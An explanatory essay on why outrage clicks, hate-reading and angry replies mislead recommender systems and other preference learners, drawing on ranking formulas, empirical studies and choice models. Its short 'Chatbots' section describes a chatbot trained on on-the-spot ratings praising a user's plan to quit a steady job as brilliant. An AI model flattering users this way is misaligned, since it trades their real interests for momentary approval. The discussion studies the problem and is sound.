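# Outrage clicks and hate-reading as evidence of what people want

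## What engagement data records and what it leaves out

Social media feeds, video sites and news apps choose what to show a person based largely on records of what that person did before. Suppose Dana, a nurse, opens a feed one evening and finds a stranger's post calling nurses lazy and overpaid. Dana writes an angry reply, checks back twice to see whether the stranger has answered, and goes to bed annoyed. The next day the feed carries two more posts by the same stranger and several by other people on the same theme, though Dana never asked for them. The feed's software had logged a reply and some minutes of viewing, and on most platforms both count in a post's favour.

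An engagement signal is a recorded action, such as a click, a reply, a share, a like or the number of seconds spent looking at a post. A recommender system is software that uses these signals to select posts. It is one kind of preference learner, a system that estimates what a person values from their behaviour or answers. Treating attention as a sign of wanting works tolerably for much of what people look at. It fails for Dana's reply, and the people who run feeds know this. In September 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, explained that X's software treats forwarding a post as a strong sign of liking it, because forwarding takes effort. If the user forwarded it out of outrage, he wrote, "we are currently not smart enough to realise that" (quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk Reveals How X Algorithm Works*).

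### How a feed ranks posts

Most platforms keep their exact formulas to themselves, but the general design is no secret. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced it together from company blogs, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation comes first and removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts what remains, potentially millions of items, to 500 or so candidates that might interest this particular user. For each candidate, machine-learning models estimate the probability that the user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the candidates by the sum, which is the ranking score:

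score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + … + other terms

A final pass adjusts the order to add variety to the top of the feed, which might otherwise be filled with posts about a single infuriating political story.

The weights are where a platform expresses how much each kind of action is worth to it. An illustrative formula from Thorburn and colleagues, which Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, reprints, gives a like the weight 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. It adds 4 times the expected viewing time, and subtracts points for the likelihood that the item is clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account. Leave viewing time and the penalties aside and imagine two posts competing for the top of Dana's feed. One is her brother's holiday photograph, with a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share. It scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.36. The other is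 the post about lazy nurses, with a 2% chance of a like, 15% of a comment and 3% of a share. It scores 0.02 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.77, and goes first. (The probabilities are invented; the arithmetic is the same with real ones.)

Dana's reply then feeds back into the estimates. Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that the prediction essentially depends on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Dana's reply is a new example of a nurse commenting on an insult to nurses. If her estimated chance of commenting on the next such post rises from 15% to 20%, that post's score rises by another 0.15.

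The forecast in this example is good, because Dana probably will reply to the next insult. Engineers train the models to predict behaviour accurately, and a model can do this very well even for behaviour the user would rather give up. The mistake is in the weight, which assigns the same positive number to every comment, whether grateful or furious.

Platforms rank by more than engagement. Thorburn and colleagues point out that some actions carry negative weights, such as pressing a button to see fewer posts of a kind, and that every large platform adds terms for quality or safety. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis whose authors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, defines engagement as a set of user behaviours "thought to correlate with value" to users, platforms or others. Engagement is still central to ranking. X released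 its feed code in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and describes the final score there as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

Companies rank posts by engagement partly for practical reasons. As Narayanan notes, every post in the feed provides some information about whether the user acted on it. A company may sincerely want its users to be glad a year from now that they kept the app, but it can't use that goal to decide which of 500 posts to show first.

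### Revealed and stated preference

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person does, from stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. The idea of revealed preference goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not followed Samuelson that far, and the dominant view today treats a preference as something in the mind. If preference is simply choice, Dana preferred the quarrel in her feed, and it makes no sense to add that she did not really want it, but if choice is only evidence of preference, it can mislead an observer about what she wanted.

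*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the second view with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill. The host means well, and a platform that cared only about its users' happiness would make the same mistake if it assumed that they wanted whatever they consumed.

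Behaviour is also limited by what is on offer. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used…* (2024), which argues that such software could improve public life online, contrasts revealed preferences with "considered" ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Someone may care a good deal about living in a country where political opponents can argue decently, but clicks can't record that wish because no button in a feed corresponds to it.

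Asking people what they want can also mislead. Ashton and Franklin (2022) note in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that people may report their preferences inaccurately and that the wording of a question can sway the answer. Stated preferences are better evidence than clicks on some matters and worse on others.

A related distinction concerns how the information reaches the platform. Explicit feedback is feedback that a user gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a press of a "not interested" button. Implicit feedback is what a system infers from other behaviour, such as watching a video to the end. Dana's reply is an awkward case. She typed it deliberately, but she addressed it to the stranger and had no thought of instructing the ranking software, so as feedback on the post it is implicit. (Usage varies: Thorburn and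 colleagues count likes, comments and shares as explicit and viewing time as implicit.)

Implicit feedback dominates because there is so much more of it than explicit ratings. Narayanan roughly calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half of the videos, leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos, and hardly anyone would rate that many.

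The effort an action takes is a fair measure of how strongly a person reacted, but a poor one of whether the reaction was favourable. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) sorts signals partly by how much deliberation and effort they take and how clearly they can be read. It classes long comments as both deliberative and onerous, yet lists comments in general as ambiguous, since people comment on what they like and on what they dislike. Even following an account is ambiguous, because some people follow accounts they dislike to keep track of them. Musk's explanation of forwarding has the same problem.

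### Outrage clicks, hate-reading and rage bait

An outrage click, like Dana's reply, is a click or other engagement prompted by anger or moral disapproval. The term refers to a single act, which may take only a second and which the person may hardly remember.

Hate-reading is the habit of knowingly reading or watching what one dislikes or disapproves of. Dictionary.com's entry for *hate-read*, a word first recorded between 2010 and 2015, mentions blogs and newspapers that the reader "professes to dislike", often in order to mock them. "Professes" is apt, because a person who returns every week to a columnist they claim to detest may be getting something out of it. The television equivalent, *hate-watch*, is a little older, and Merriam-Webster dates its first known use to 2008.

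Rage bait is content made to gain engagement by provoking anger. Oxford University Press chose the term as its word of the year for 2025, and *The Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is rage bait* (2025) reports that its use had tripled in twelve months. The earliest example the publisher found is a 2002 message on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, about how a driver reacts when another driver flashes their headlights to get past. Clickbait is similar but more often appeals to curiosity.

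Rage bait is content made to provoke anger, and an outrage click is one made out of anger, so either can occur without the other. The stranger who wrote about nurses may have been sincere, in which case Dana's outrage click was not on rage bait. Plenty of people also open obvious bait because they find it funny.

### Four attitudes behind one click

A recorded click is compatible with at least four different states of mind. Attention means only that someone looked or acted. Approval means agreeing with or liking what the item says or does. Wanting means being moved, at that moment, to look at something or to continue. Endorsing means judging on reflection that the item deserved one's attention.

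Engagement signals come closest to recording attention, but they don't always record even that. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the example of users who reshare a link without having opened it. Approval, wanting and regret have to be inferred. Dana gave the post her attention and badly wanted to answer it, but she did not approve of it. By breakfast she regretted it, judging that the evening had been wasted and that she would rather not have spent her attention that way.

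The table describes four people whose platform records might look much the same, each showing a click followed by several minutes of reading or watching.

| Case | Approves of the item? | Wants to look at the time? | Endorses it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist monitors a hostile outlet for work | No | Hardly; the job requires it | Yes |
| A viewer watches celebrity gossip as a guilty pleasure | Yes, enjoys it | Yes | No |
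| A user quarrels with a stranger and later regrets it | No | Yes | No |
| A reader follows a report on a hospital that hid patients' deaths | Yes, values the report | Yes, though it is upsetting | Yes |

The best response from a feed differs from reader to reader. The journalist needs the hostile outlet to keep appearing, but probably not a dozen imitators of it. The person drawn into a quarrel would be better off seeing less of what started it. Neither approves of what they read, so if a system could detect disapproval and demoted everything that attracted it, it would help the person in the quarrel but hinder the journalist.

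The reader of the hospital report is furious at the hospital, but feels something closer to gratitude towards the report and the people who wrote it. This reader may still press an angry-face button and may share the report with a comment full of capital letters. Software that only measures how angry a comment sounds will put this reader in the same group as Dana. Demoting whatever makes people angry would then push the hospital report down the rankings along with the rage bait.

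Philosophers have long distinguished wanting something from endorsing that want. Brown draws on Harry Frankfurt, who separated the desires people merely have from those they endorse on reflection; the standard example is an addict who tries to quit and fails. Ashton and Franklin build a similar grid for recommender systems, based on whether a person likes or dislikes something and whether they are pleased or displeased about that. It includes guilty pleasures, which people like but wish they didn't, and "righteous hatred", a dislike that a person is glad to have. The journalist in the table is slightly different because she endorses reading the outlet, and might not care whether her dislike of it reflects well on her.

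What people endorse need not always take priority over what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the perspective that a person's actual preferences are those of the long-run, reflective self, but a reader may reasonably disagree. Ashton and Franklin observe that someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to be rid of it. A feed that offered only what its users would defend the next morning might be rather joyless. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) question whether satisfying preferences gives recommender systems a coherent justification at all. The argument here requires only the weaker claim that wanting differs from endorsing and that an observer cannot tell from a click which was present.

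### Chatbots

Chatbots learn from people's reactions too. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers collect judgments of a model's answers, for instance by asking people which of two answers is better or by counting thumbs-up clicks. They commonly train a second model to predict these judgments, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well on the predictions. A company can also log how long each conversation lasts and whether the user comes back. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach to making AI systems behave well assumes that people's preferences adequately represent their values.

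Chatbot ratings are only partly comparable to feed engagement, because a rating is explicit feedback and is less often motivated by anger. But a rating given on the spot mostly reflects approval at that moment. A user who is told that their plan to leave a steady job is brilliant may well press thumbs-up, but six months later may wish the chatbot had asked how they would pay the rent.

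## Why people click on, reply to and share what they dislike

Dana stopped scrolling at the post about lazy nurses, opened the thread, typed an angry answer and came back twice to see whether the stranger had responded. She did not like the post, share it or follow its author. A feed may count any of these actions as engagement, but they differ in effort and in who sees them. Opening a thread takes a second, and nobody else sees it. A reply takes more effort and addresses the author. A share shows the post to the sharer's friends, under the sharer's name.

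### Clicks

Much of the evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, an American website that was one of the most successful producers of clickbait in the 2010s. Its editors showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained the records of 22,743 of these tests and analysed the 12,448 that compared different headlines. Since every headline in a test led to the same story, the comparison isolates the effect of the wording.

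In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by about 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These percentages are relative. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so adding a word like "awful" would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or three more clicks per 10,000 views. That difference matters to a publisher with hundreds of millions of views, but it explains very little about why any one visitor clicked.

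The team also counted words associated with particular emotions. Words of sadness increased clicks, while words of joy and fear reduced them. The researchers had predicted that anger words would affect clicks too, but they found no measurable effect, though a follow-up test could not rule out a small one. In an exploratory analysis of 24 blends of basic emotions, outrage and disapproval were associated with more clicks, but this is weak evidence because testing so many blends could produce a few positive results by chance.

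Negative words are a poor measure of readers' disapproval. A reader who opens a sad story about a bullied child may be glad to have read it, and Robertson and colleagues caution that their data do not show how readers felt.

A more direct test is whether people open posts from the political side they oppose. For *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) built a mock social network and filled it with real posts by British election candidates or American senators, balanced between left and right. Participants had two minutes to browse. They saw roughly the first hundred characters of each post and could press "Read more", "Like" or "Share".

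The researchers then measured how strongly a participant's politics predicted each action. A participant one standard deviation further to the right had only about 8% higher odds of expanding a right-leaning post rather than a left-leaning one. For likes and shares, the odds nearly doubled, and they more than tripled in a sample that matched the American population on key demographics. Participants read posts from both sides almost evenly but favored their own side when liking and sharing. However, some hurried participants may have missed a post's slant in its first hundred characters, and Barrie and colleagues acknowledge that clearer cues on a real platform could make reading more partisan.

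### Likes and shares

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analyzed 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word referring to the opposing political side, such as a politician's name or a label like "leftist", was associated with about 67% higher odds of a share. Each negative emotion word was associated with about 14% higher odds, and words for one's own side made no reliable difference. The association for opposing-side words was stronger in politicians' posts (99% per word) than in those of news outlets (41%).

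Posts about opponents also drew many more "angry" reactions, probably from people who were angry at the politician the post attacked rather than, like Dana, at the post itself. One conservative outlet urged Americans to watch Joe Biden's "latest brain freeze" in a tweet that was among the most widely shared from the conservative outlets, and most of the people who shared it presumably enjoyed it. "Haha" reactions rose along with the angry ones. Rathje and colleagues could not see who was reacting, so their data alone do not show what the anger was aimed at. The study is also correlational, so it cannot establish that mentioning an opponent caused the extra shares.

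In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) used a language model to label more than 17 million German tweets from 2021 to 2023. They distinguished criticism, which treats an opponent as a legitimate participant in politics, from "antagonization", which treats the opponent as an enemy or an object of contempt. About a third of the tweets antagonized someone. Within each political camp, users retweeted criticism and antagonization up to twice as often as tweets with neither.

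The researchers inferred the camps from who retweets whom, so retweets stay within a camp partly because of the method. The method doesn't account for the extra retweets that attacks receive, which fit the simplest explanation, that people share an attack on their opponents because they agree with it. In *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025), politicians' tweets against the other side received about 3.2 times as many likes and 1.7 times as many retweets as tweets in favour of their own. The likes also suggest agreement, since people seem unlikely to press "like" to object to a tweet.

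Bad news in general does not draw the same engagement. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no overall difference in shares. The shortfall was slightly larger for political news.

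These results seem to conflict because the studies compare different things. The Upworthy study compared differently worded headlines for the same story. Talaga and colleagues compared posts about different events, so a negative post might report a flood or a stabbing, with no opponent for readers to blame. Rathje and colleagues measured mentions of political opponents, mostly in posts to audiences who shared the hostility.

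The engagement that hateful comments get also depends on the audience. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026), an analysis of online hate in Singapore, includes 1,033 Facebook threads that contained both hateful and neutral comments about social groups. The hateful comments got less engagement than the neutral ones in the same threads. Hateful comments about immigrants got considerably more engagement than those about religious groups, which suggests that readers were selective about the hostility they rewarded.

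People sometimes share a post to condemn it, which was the case that troubled Musk. None of these studies measures how often they do so. A system that treats a share as approval will probably be right most of the time on political material, but it will be wrong about the posts that a user most wants others to despise.

### Replies and comments

Psychologists have long found that people avoid information that contradicts their beliefs, yet political posts seem to attract many comments from opponents. Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz, who study consumer behaviour, investigated this in a series of experiments and called what they found the confrontation effect. *The confrontation effect revealed* (Dolan, 2024) describes how the experiments were designed.

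The first three studies used Facebook advertisements. Mochon and Schwartz wrote posts for and against gun control, Obamacare and Donald Trump, and showed them to American users whom Facebook's targeting tools identified as liberal or conservative. On all three topics, people clicked and commented more on posts that opposed their views. Mochon told Dolan that in some situations users were four times as likely to engage with a post they disagreed with as with one they agreed with. That was the largest gap, so the typical one was presumably smaller.

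Results from Facebook advertisements are hard to interpret because Facebook's software learns who responds to each version and can show different versions to different sorts of people. An opposing post may have reached the more argumentative members of its target group. The online experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided who saw what. In one of them, 1,001 participants read a tweet for vegetarianism and a tweet against it, and were more likely to comment on the one that conflicted with their own diet. Meat-eaters who replied to the vegetarian tweet often expressed anger or disgust.

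In another experiment, researchers showed 802 participants tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants could comment, while others could choose to see more from the same author. Participants were more likely to comment when a tweet contradicted their views, but less likely to want more from its author. Dana did the same when she answered the stranger without following them. A feed that responds to her comment by showing her more of the stranger's posts gives her what participants tended to turn down.

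Two further studies looked at when the effect is strongest. On Facebook, posts about gun control that called for action provoked more engagement from opponents than posts that only gave information. Among 803 online participants, the effect appeared for vaccines but not for smartphone brands. Mochon and Schwartz (OBHDP, 2024) attribute the effect to outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust directed at other people. A demand to change the law would plausibly arouse more outrage than a fact sheet or a rival smartphone brand.

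A newer Facebook study supports part of this account, but people who disagree seem to be over-represented only in the comments, not in engagement as a whole. For *Social Media Comments*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, and advertised its posts to about 131,000 users in early 2025. About 1.3% of the people reached in strongly Republican areas left a comment, compared with 0.8% in strongly Democratic areas. The rate of supportive comments was about 0.3% in both, so the extra comments came from critics. Reactions such as likes and hearts were more common in Democratic areas (10%) than in Republican ones (7.5%). Because reactions are much more common than comments, total engagement was higher in the Democratic areas, where users were more likely to be supporters.

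Donati and Song then showed some of the same posts to about a million new users. They varied only the comments shown beneath each post, which they took from the first round. Compared with an empty comment section, critical comments raised the rate of new comments, reactions and shares by roughly 45%, and clicks through to the organisation's website by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect.

The increase was concentrated in conservative areas, where many readers would have agreed with the critics, so some of them may have been joining in with allies rather than confronting a view they disliked. In a companion experiment with about 5,000 participants, seeing critical comments reduced donations to the organisation by 7.5%.

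### What happens when hostile posts disappear

The studies so far compare one post with another, so they cannot show whether hostile material keeps people on a site. Someone who skips an insult may read the next post instead. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* by persuading 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension on their computers. The extension scored each piece of text for toxicity, an estimate of the share of people who would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. After two weeks of observation, it hid all text scoring above 0.3 from a randomly chosen group for six weeks, without telling them.

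The extension hid about 7% of the posts and comments that this group would have seen. Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and they saw 27% fewer advertisements there. Time on YouTube fell by about 7%. Users opened Twitter less often, but the change in their time there was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall drop in engagement is statistically clear under the researchers' main method but only marginal under a stricter one, so it is more certain that engagement fell than by how much.

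Users opened the comments under posts, which only the platform can see them do, 24% less often on Facebook and 13% less often on Twitter. Public actions, such as liking, posting and retweeting, showed no consistent change. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to read toxic material than to like or retweet it, because doing so looks like an endorsement. This is consistent with the gap Barrie and colleagues found between reading and liking.

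If use measures satisfaction, hiding the insults made these people worse off. The experimenters disagree. They describe a user who dislikes toxic posts but cannot resist reading the comments once one appears. More insults would make such a user more engaged but less happy. The experiment could not show which view is right. A closing survey found no detectable change in well-being, but only about half the participants answered it. Users also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites such as Reddit, perhaps looking for livelier arguments, or perhaps just because they had the time.

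Newspaper subscriptions make it possible to compare what people read with what they pay for. Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, followed the registered readers of a leading European newspaper for 40 weeks. They used shifts in what the editors happened to publish to estimate the effect of polarizing articles, including those with emotional, us-versus-them language. More such articles led readers to spend longer on the site but did not increase subscriptions. During a national election, they reduced subscriptions and increased cancellations.

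Yan and Miller estimate that during the election, one additional click on an us-versus-them article cut a reader's weekly chance of subscribing by 1.6 percentage points. The average weekly chance was only 0.63%, and it cannot fall below zero, so the estimate is better evidence that the chance fell than of how far it fell. To subscribe, a reader has to decide that the newspaper as a whole, though not each article, is worth about $35 a month. Spending a few more minutes reading did not bring readers closer to that decision.

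### Motives

Anger only partly explains why people engage with what they dislike, because an angry person can also close the app. Several motives might keep someone reading or make them reply, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Curiosity is the best-supported explanation. According to the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, turned the theory into a formula for recommender systems. In their version, a person must already know something about a subject to notice that anything is missing. Dana knows a lot about nursing, so a stranger's claim that nurses are overpaid makes her wonder who the stranger is and what they could mean. When Li and Tuzhilin added estimated curiosity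 to the recommendations of a large Asian video service, clicks and viewing time rose. They did not examine videos that people disliked.

The toxic-content team ran a survey experiment on disliked material with 4,120 American adults. Participants copied out the text of a social media post, supposedly as practice for a paid job, and could open the comments beneath it. Some saw a post whose author declared a hatred of Black people, while others saw the same sentence about Mondays. The racist version made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments, against an average of about 35%. People who saw it also rated the practice posts as less entertaining, at 24 out of 100 on average, compared with 35 among those who saw the version about Mondays.

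People therefore looked further into something they enjoyed less. Those who saw the racist post also asked for about 60 cents more to copy out a hundred similar posts, though this difference was not statistically reliable in some checks. By contrast, participants rated a profane insult as more entertaining than a polite version, and any increase in clicks was small enough to be chance. The researchers attributed the clicks on the racist post to curiosity. Some participants may have been hoping to find that somebody had objected, which is also a kind of curiosity, but one that people would defend more readily than a taste for ugly arguments.

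Correcting a falsehood is probably the motive people would most like to claim. If Dana had posted nurses' actual pay scales to inform other readers, she might have thought the effort worthwhile even if it spoiled her evening. The available evidence that people act on this motive is modest. In the first round of Donati and Song's study, between 7.5% and 11% of comments offered facts or elaboration, while about a third to a half contained offensive language. A short correction might not count as informative, and racial justice posts may attract unusually bitter comments, but most commenters were not supplying information.

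Many people who reply to posts they dislike may want to feel better. In the last of Mochon and Schwartz's experiments, 400 participants read tweets by Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and only some of them could comment. Among those who disagreed with a tweet, the people who could comment were less outraged afterwards than those who could not. In Tulane University's *Rage clicks*, Mochon describes a strong drive to voice outrage at people one disagrees with. Relief is a real benefit, and someone who vents for a minute and moves on may not regret it. But the post caused the outrage in the first place, so the relief gives the person no reason to want another post like it.

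Defending one's group explains sharing better than private clicking, because sharing shows friends which side a person is on. Rathje and colleagues suggest that where politics is driven by mutual dislike, attacking the other side is an effective way to look like a loyal member of one's own. *Love Him for the Enemies He Has Made* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,742 American conservatives read inflammatory pro-gun messages. They expected the messages to offend liberals and counted that in the messages' favour. The more they disliked Democratic politicians, the more highly they thought of the sender, whom they took to be unwilling to compromise. After calm reflection, many people would endorse standing up for their group, but perhaps fewer would endorse every insult they had shared while doing so.

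Monitoring opponents is the easiest motive to defend and one of the hardest to detect. Journalists, campaigners and moderators do it for work, and ordinary citizens may want to know what the other side is saying. Yan and Miller found that when the newspaper published more articles opposed to a reader's usual leaning on economics, globalization or the environment, the reader read more of them. The small part that politics played in "Read more" clicks is consistent with this finding. Both results could reflect monitoring, open-mindedness or interest in the subject. The vaccine experiment suggests that only a minority of people monitor opponents deliberately, since most monitors would presumably want to see more from the author, and participants tended not to.

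Finally, contempt can be enjoyable. Media scholars, following Jonathan Gray, use the term "anti-fan" for someone who strongly dislikes a programme or celebrity, and some anti-fans know the object of their dislike as well as any fan does. Friends can enjoy hate-watching a programme together and joking about it. The "haha" reactions to posts about political opponents probably often reflect the same pleasure, and the higher entertainment ratings for the profane insult may too, but neither measures contempt. This motive explains habitual hate-reading better than curiosity does, because someone who has read a columnist for years has little left to be curious about but can still look forward to being appalled. Whether such readers would endorse the habit probably depends on whether they see it as a hobby or a vice.

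### Which actions are hardest to interpret

By a rough calculation from Donati and Song's figures, about 95% of reactions in Democratic areas were supportive (9.5% of the audience, out of 10% for all reactions), as were about 93% in Republican areas. Of the comments on the same posts, roughly 38% were supportive in Democratic areas and 23% in Republican ones. A feed that treated every reaction to these posts as approval would seldom have been wrong, but one that treated every comment as approval would have been wrong more often than not, especially in Republican areas, where people liked the posts less.

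Comments are the most misleading of the common signals if software counts them all as positive, but they are also among the easiest to clarify because their text can be read. A click on "Read more" has no text and is equally weak evidence of approval and disapproval. The platform can learn more only by looking at what the user does next. An angry-face reaction shows the emotion clearly, but the user may be angry at the post or at the person it attacks.

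Likes and shares reveal approval fairly well, at least for political posts, though not whether the person would endorse the time spent on them.

Most of this evidence concerns politics, much of it American, on Facebook and on Twitter before it became X. Short video has been studied less. *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that videos with negative sentiment attracted more likes, comments, shares and views, but these totals cannot show whether supporters or opponents were responding. There is even less evidence on motives. Experimenters usually show a participant one or two unwelcome posts and record a single response, which is a reasonable way to study an outrage click but much less suited to explaining why a hate-reader comes back every week.

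## What a preference learner infers from an angry reply

Most preference learners assume that the more people value something, the more likely they are to choose it. Economists and computer scientists independently turned this assumption into nearly the same formula, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Economists call it the logit model and use it to predict, for example, how car buyers would respond to a lower tax. In machine learning, it underlies much of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour.

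When the only options are to click on a post or scroll past it, the formula becomes very short:

log-odds of a click = value of the post

If p is the chance of a click, the log-odds is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). "Value" means latent value, the post's unobserved worth to the user compared with scrolling past.

Suppose people click on post A 20% of the time and on post B 10% of the time. The odds of a click are 1 to 4 for A and 1 to 9 for B, so the log-odds are −1.39 and −2.20. Both are negative because people usually scroll past. The learner infers that A is worth 0.81 more than B. If A is the post about lazy nurses, B is a holiday photograph, and everyone who opened A was furious, the difference is still 0.81, because the formula has no term for anger.

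A feed can rank posts by weighted predictions without estimating how much users value them, but a positive weight on clicks or comments has the same effect as treating an angry reply as a sign that the user values the post.

The formula works well where people have little reason to choose what they dislike. Travellers, for example, rarely choose a route because it angers them. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16–24%.

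### A second reason to click

A more realistic formula would add a second cause, which I will label provocation, meaning a post's power to draw a click by making someone angry:

log-odds of a click = value + provocation

Many explanations now fit the click rates of A and B. These three all predict exactly 20% for A and 10% for B.

| Explanation | Value of A | Provocation of A | Value of B | Provocation of B |
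|---|---|---|---|---|
| People value A more | −1.39 | 0 | −2.20 | 0 |
| People value both equally, but A provokes them | −2.20 | 0.81 | −2.20 | 0 |
| People value A less, but it provokes them a lot | −3.20 | 1.81 | −2.20 | 0 |

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions are enough to determine it. The sum of value and provocation is identifiable here, but how much each contributes is not.

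Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that people's choices between pairs of options reveal only differences in value. Adding 5 to the value of every post would leave the order of a feed unchanged. The ambiguity in the table matters because the explanations imply different answers about which post should come first. Brown makes the same point about videos that people watch only because they are eye-catching.

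More data makes the estimated difference between the two sums more precise, but all three explanations still fit. After 1,000 views of each post, the estimate of 0.81 has a margin of error of about 0.26. After 100,000 views of each, the margin is about 0.03. If the learner's formula leaves out provocation, more data will only increase its confidence that people value A more.

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans simulate a learner that grows more confident in a wrong conclusion. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. One learner assumes that she acts rationally apart from random noise. After she relaxes for six days, it is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she does the work, its estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because it can explain her behavior only as noise. A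 learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

A preference learner can also predict behavior accurately while being wrong about what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models this person as enjoying boredom will predict their behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

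*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for people whose perception is skewed. In an invented example, a viewer would enjoy 30% of a channel's videos if they judged them accurately, but they mistake half of the bad ones for good ones. To them, 65% of the videos seem good (30% plus half of the remaining 70%). A clear-sighted viewer of a better channel, where 65% of the videos really are good, would learn from experience and choose exactly the same way. An observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess which viewer is which, however long the record is.

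### From an action to the chance of disapproval

The learner could infer a user's attitude from an action if it had data on how often people act on posts they approve of and on posts they don't. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user sees 10,000 posts, approves of 7,000 and disapproves of 3,000.

| Action | Chance if she approves | Chance if she disapproves | Actions on approved posts | Actions on disapproved posts | Share of actions that are disapproving |
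|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 10% | 20% | 700 | 600 | 46% |
| Reply | 1% | 5% | 70 | 150 | 68% |
| Like | 8% | 0.2% | 560 | 6 | 1% |

The last column uses Bayes' rule to combine how common each attitude is with how often it leads to the action. Before the user does anything, the chance that she disapproves of a given post is 30%. A click raises it to about 46%, a reply raises it to about 68% (150 divided by 220), and a like lowers it to about 1%.

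This calculation depends on how much more often the action follows one attitude than the other. Here a reply is evidence of disapproval, so a feed that gives replies a large positive weight treats disapproval as approval in two replies out of three.

The answers depend on the percentages in the table, but an engagement log records only that the user replied to 220 of the 10,000 posts. Suppose instead that she replies to about 2.7% of the posts she approves of and 1% of those she disapproves of. That gives 190 approving replies and 30 disapproving ones. The total is still 220, but the chance that a reply is disapproving falls from 68% to 14%. This is the same problem as the split between value and provocation. The platform could solve it for replies by reading a sample of them, but not for clicks.

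### Reading behaviour as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general recipe for learning what people value from almost anything they do. The learner needs a list of the options the person was choosing between. It also needs a "grounding", which links each option to an outcome the person might care about. It then assumes that the person chose approximately rationally:

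P(option) = exp(β × value of its outcome) ÷ the sum of the same term over all the options

β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the choice is random, and at very high values the person almost never errs. With two options and β set to 1, the formula is the same as the click formula.

The method also applies to behaviour that nobody intended as feedback. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so the robot should conclude that stopping was better than what it was about to do. Shoes lined up neatly by a front door are evidence that somebody in the house cares about tidiness, because someone had to arrange them.

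An angry reply fits the recipe too, but the learner can easily get the grounding wrong. A feed that rewards comments in effect links "reply" to the outcome "more posts like this" and "scroll past" to "fewer". But Dana was choosing between answering an insult and letting it stand. If the learner grounds her options in those outcomes, the same formula yields the correct conclusion that she cares about defending nurses, and gives no reason to show her more insults.

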